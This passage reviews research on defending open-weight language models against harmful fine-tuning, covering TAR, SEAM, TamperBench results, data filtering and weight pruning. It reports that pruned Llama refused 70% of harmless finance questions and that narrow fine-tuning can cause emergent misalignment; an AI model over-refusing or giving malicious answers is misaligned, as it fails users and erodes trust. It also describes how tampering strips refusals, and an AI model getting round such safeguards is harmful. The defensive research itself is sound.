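Some defences aim at the effects of fine-tuning directly and leave the internal arrangement to the optimiser. One of the best known is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. During its training, it repeatedly simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning, measures how strongly the resulting model prefers harmful answers to refusals, and adjusts the original weights to reduce that preference. In simplified form, it minimises

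preference for harmful answers after a simulated attack + λ × damage to ordinary behaviour

where λ sets how much weight ordinary behaviour gets. Nothing in this formula rewards using more heads. TAR could succeed by spreading refusal widely, by increasing the margin, or by moving the weights to a region where harmful training makes slow progress.

A newer method, SEAM, tries to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. It trains the model so that the gradient for harmful answers points in the opposite direction to the gradient for ordinary ones. A fine-tuning step that makes the model better at harmful answers then makes it worse at everything else. But the gradients describe only small steps from the current weights, so their opposition could fade as fine-tuning continues.

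Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that models protected by TAR or SEAM could still be made to stop refusing harmful requests without any fine-tuning. Harmful compliance rose from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%, though TAR was more resistant than SEAM in most of these tests. The researchers attribute this to both methods suppressing harmful behaviour while leaving the underlying knowledge in the model. Defending against one kind of tampering had not made refusal robust in general, and the researchers' own additional training reduced the attacks' success rates by only 10–20%.

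The broadest evaluation of fine-tuning and other tampering is *TamperBench*, which tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and tampering method, the researchers ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. They graded answers from 0 to 1 for how willing, specific and convincing they were. All 21 models scored above 0.74 in their worst case.

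Five of the 21 were defended versions of Llama-3-8B, including one trained with TAR. Two others used ReFAT and latent adversarial training, the defences most similar in approach to attention head dropout. Their results suggest that training a model to refuse while its internal activity is disturbed does not by itself protect it against every attack by someone who has the weights.

Taking the worst of many trials gives higher scores than a typical attempt would achieve. The measure is still reasonable, because someone who has downloaded a model can keep trying. But a worst-case score doesn't measure whether a defence made tampering slower or more expensive, which is the most likely benefit of redundancy.

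According to a review by Casper and colleagues, cited in *TamperBench*, developers of new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while other researchers have found that state-of-the-art defences resist several hundred. The gap may partly reflect how hard each group tried to break the defences.

Such tests are also rare for the most capable open models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that most technical reports on these models include no tampering evaluation. The only exception it identifies is GPT-OSS, for which OpenAI published results of adversarial fine-tuning before release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI found that the fine-tuned versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. The test measured how dangerous the model could become, so a model could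 pass it even after losing all its refusals.

### Taking away the ability to do harm

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data means safety no longer depends on refusal surviving tampering. If a model never learned how to make a biological weapon, retraining it to comply does little to help an attacker, however many heads refusal depended on. In *Deep Ignorance*, this protection survived fine-tuning unless the prompt also supplied the missing text. Filtering works better against harms that require specialised technical knowledge, which comes from a limited number of documents, than against threatening or deceptive messages, which require little beyond ordinary skill with language.

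In April 2026, Orgad, Wei and colleagues reported a third possibility in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They looked for weights that help a model write harmful answers but matter little for harmless ones, and set them to zero. Removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of a model's weights (40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model) sharply reduced harmful answers. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size, spread over the same parts of the model, had almost no effect.

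The pruned models also refused more often, which alone could explain a fall in harmful answers. The researchers therefore disabled refusal as well and measured how much of the reduction remained. The table shows the largest fall in harmfulness they achieved without losing more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on trivia questions.

| Model | Fall in harmfulness with refusal disabled |
|---|---|
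| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 91.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after preference optimisation | 94.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after imitation only | 38.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.7% |

In the first four models, the ability to write harmful answers depends on weights that can be removed separately from refusal. In the last two, most of the ability remained after those weights were removed. Mistral-7B had no explicit safety training, and the OLMo model had not yet gone through preference optimisation. Orgad and colleagues infer that safety training gradually concentrates the weights needed for harmful answers, but say they can't separate its effect from that of further training in general without a controlled experiment.

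The percentages are also a best case, because they come from the benchmark the researchers used to select the weights, with the most favourable setting for each model. On a separate set of requests, with one fixed setting per model and refusal disabled, pruning lowered Llama's harmfulness score only from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46.

How well the change lasts depends on the training that follows. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned pruned and unpruned models on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions, and measured how harmful the models' answers to harmful requests were, on a scale from 0 to 1.

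| Model | Unpruned | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.22 | 0.15 |

Pruning therefore gave useful protection against accidental damage, especially in Llama. Some of this protection may come from the pruned models' greater caution. The pruned Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about personal finance, compared with 2% before pruning.

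Training on harmful examples restored much, but not all, of the pruned models' ability to write harmful answers, which suggests that the knowledge had survived pruning. A second judge rated how useful the answers would be to a malicious user, and gave the unpruned models a median of 9 out of 10 after the same training. The pruned models scored lower overall, and more of their answers looked like instructions but had little usable content.

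The study also compared where the model's abilities to refuse and to give harmful answers are vulnerable. For refusal, removing the relevant weights from five to seven neighbouring layers had the same effect as removing them from every layer. For harmful answers, the search found no block of a quarter of the layers or fewer where this was true, because the few weights involved are spread across many layers. Refusal had a bottleneck, and backups elsewhere in the model did not make up for losing it.

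Refusal may still have more than one weak point. The researchers compared their set of refusal weights in Llama with a set about 2,600 times as large, chosen by the earlier method of Wei and colleagues. Removing either set weakened refusal. They describe the 0.02% overlap between the sets as near zero, but the difference in size makes that figure hard to interpret. If it is the number of shared weights divided by the number of distinct weights across both sets, it could never exceed 0.04%, and about half of the smaller set would lie inside the larger one.

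Removing weights before fine-tuning can also limit how far new bad behaviour spreads. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful advice, for example about medicine, sometimes makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues reduced this spread in all three models they tested by removing a small set of weights before fine-tuning, though the models still learned to give the bad medical advice. Removing the weights for harmful answers reduced the spread only occasionally and by much less, so protecting a model against one effect of fine-tuning did not reliably protect it against another.
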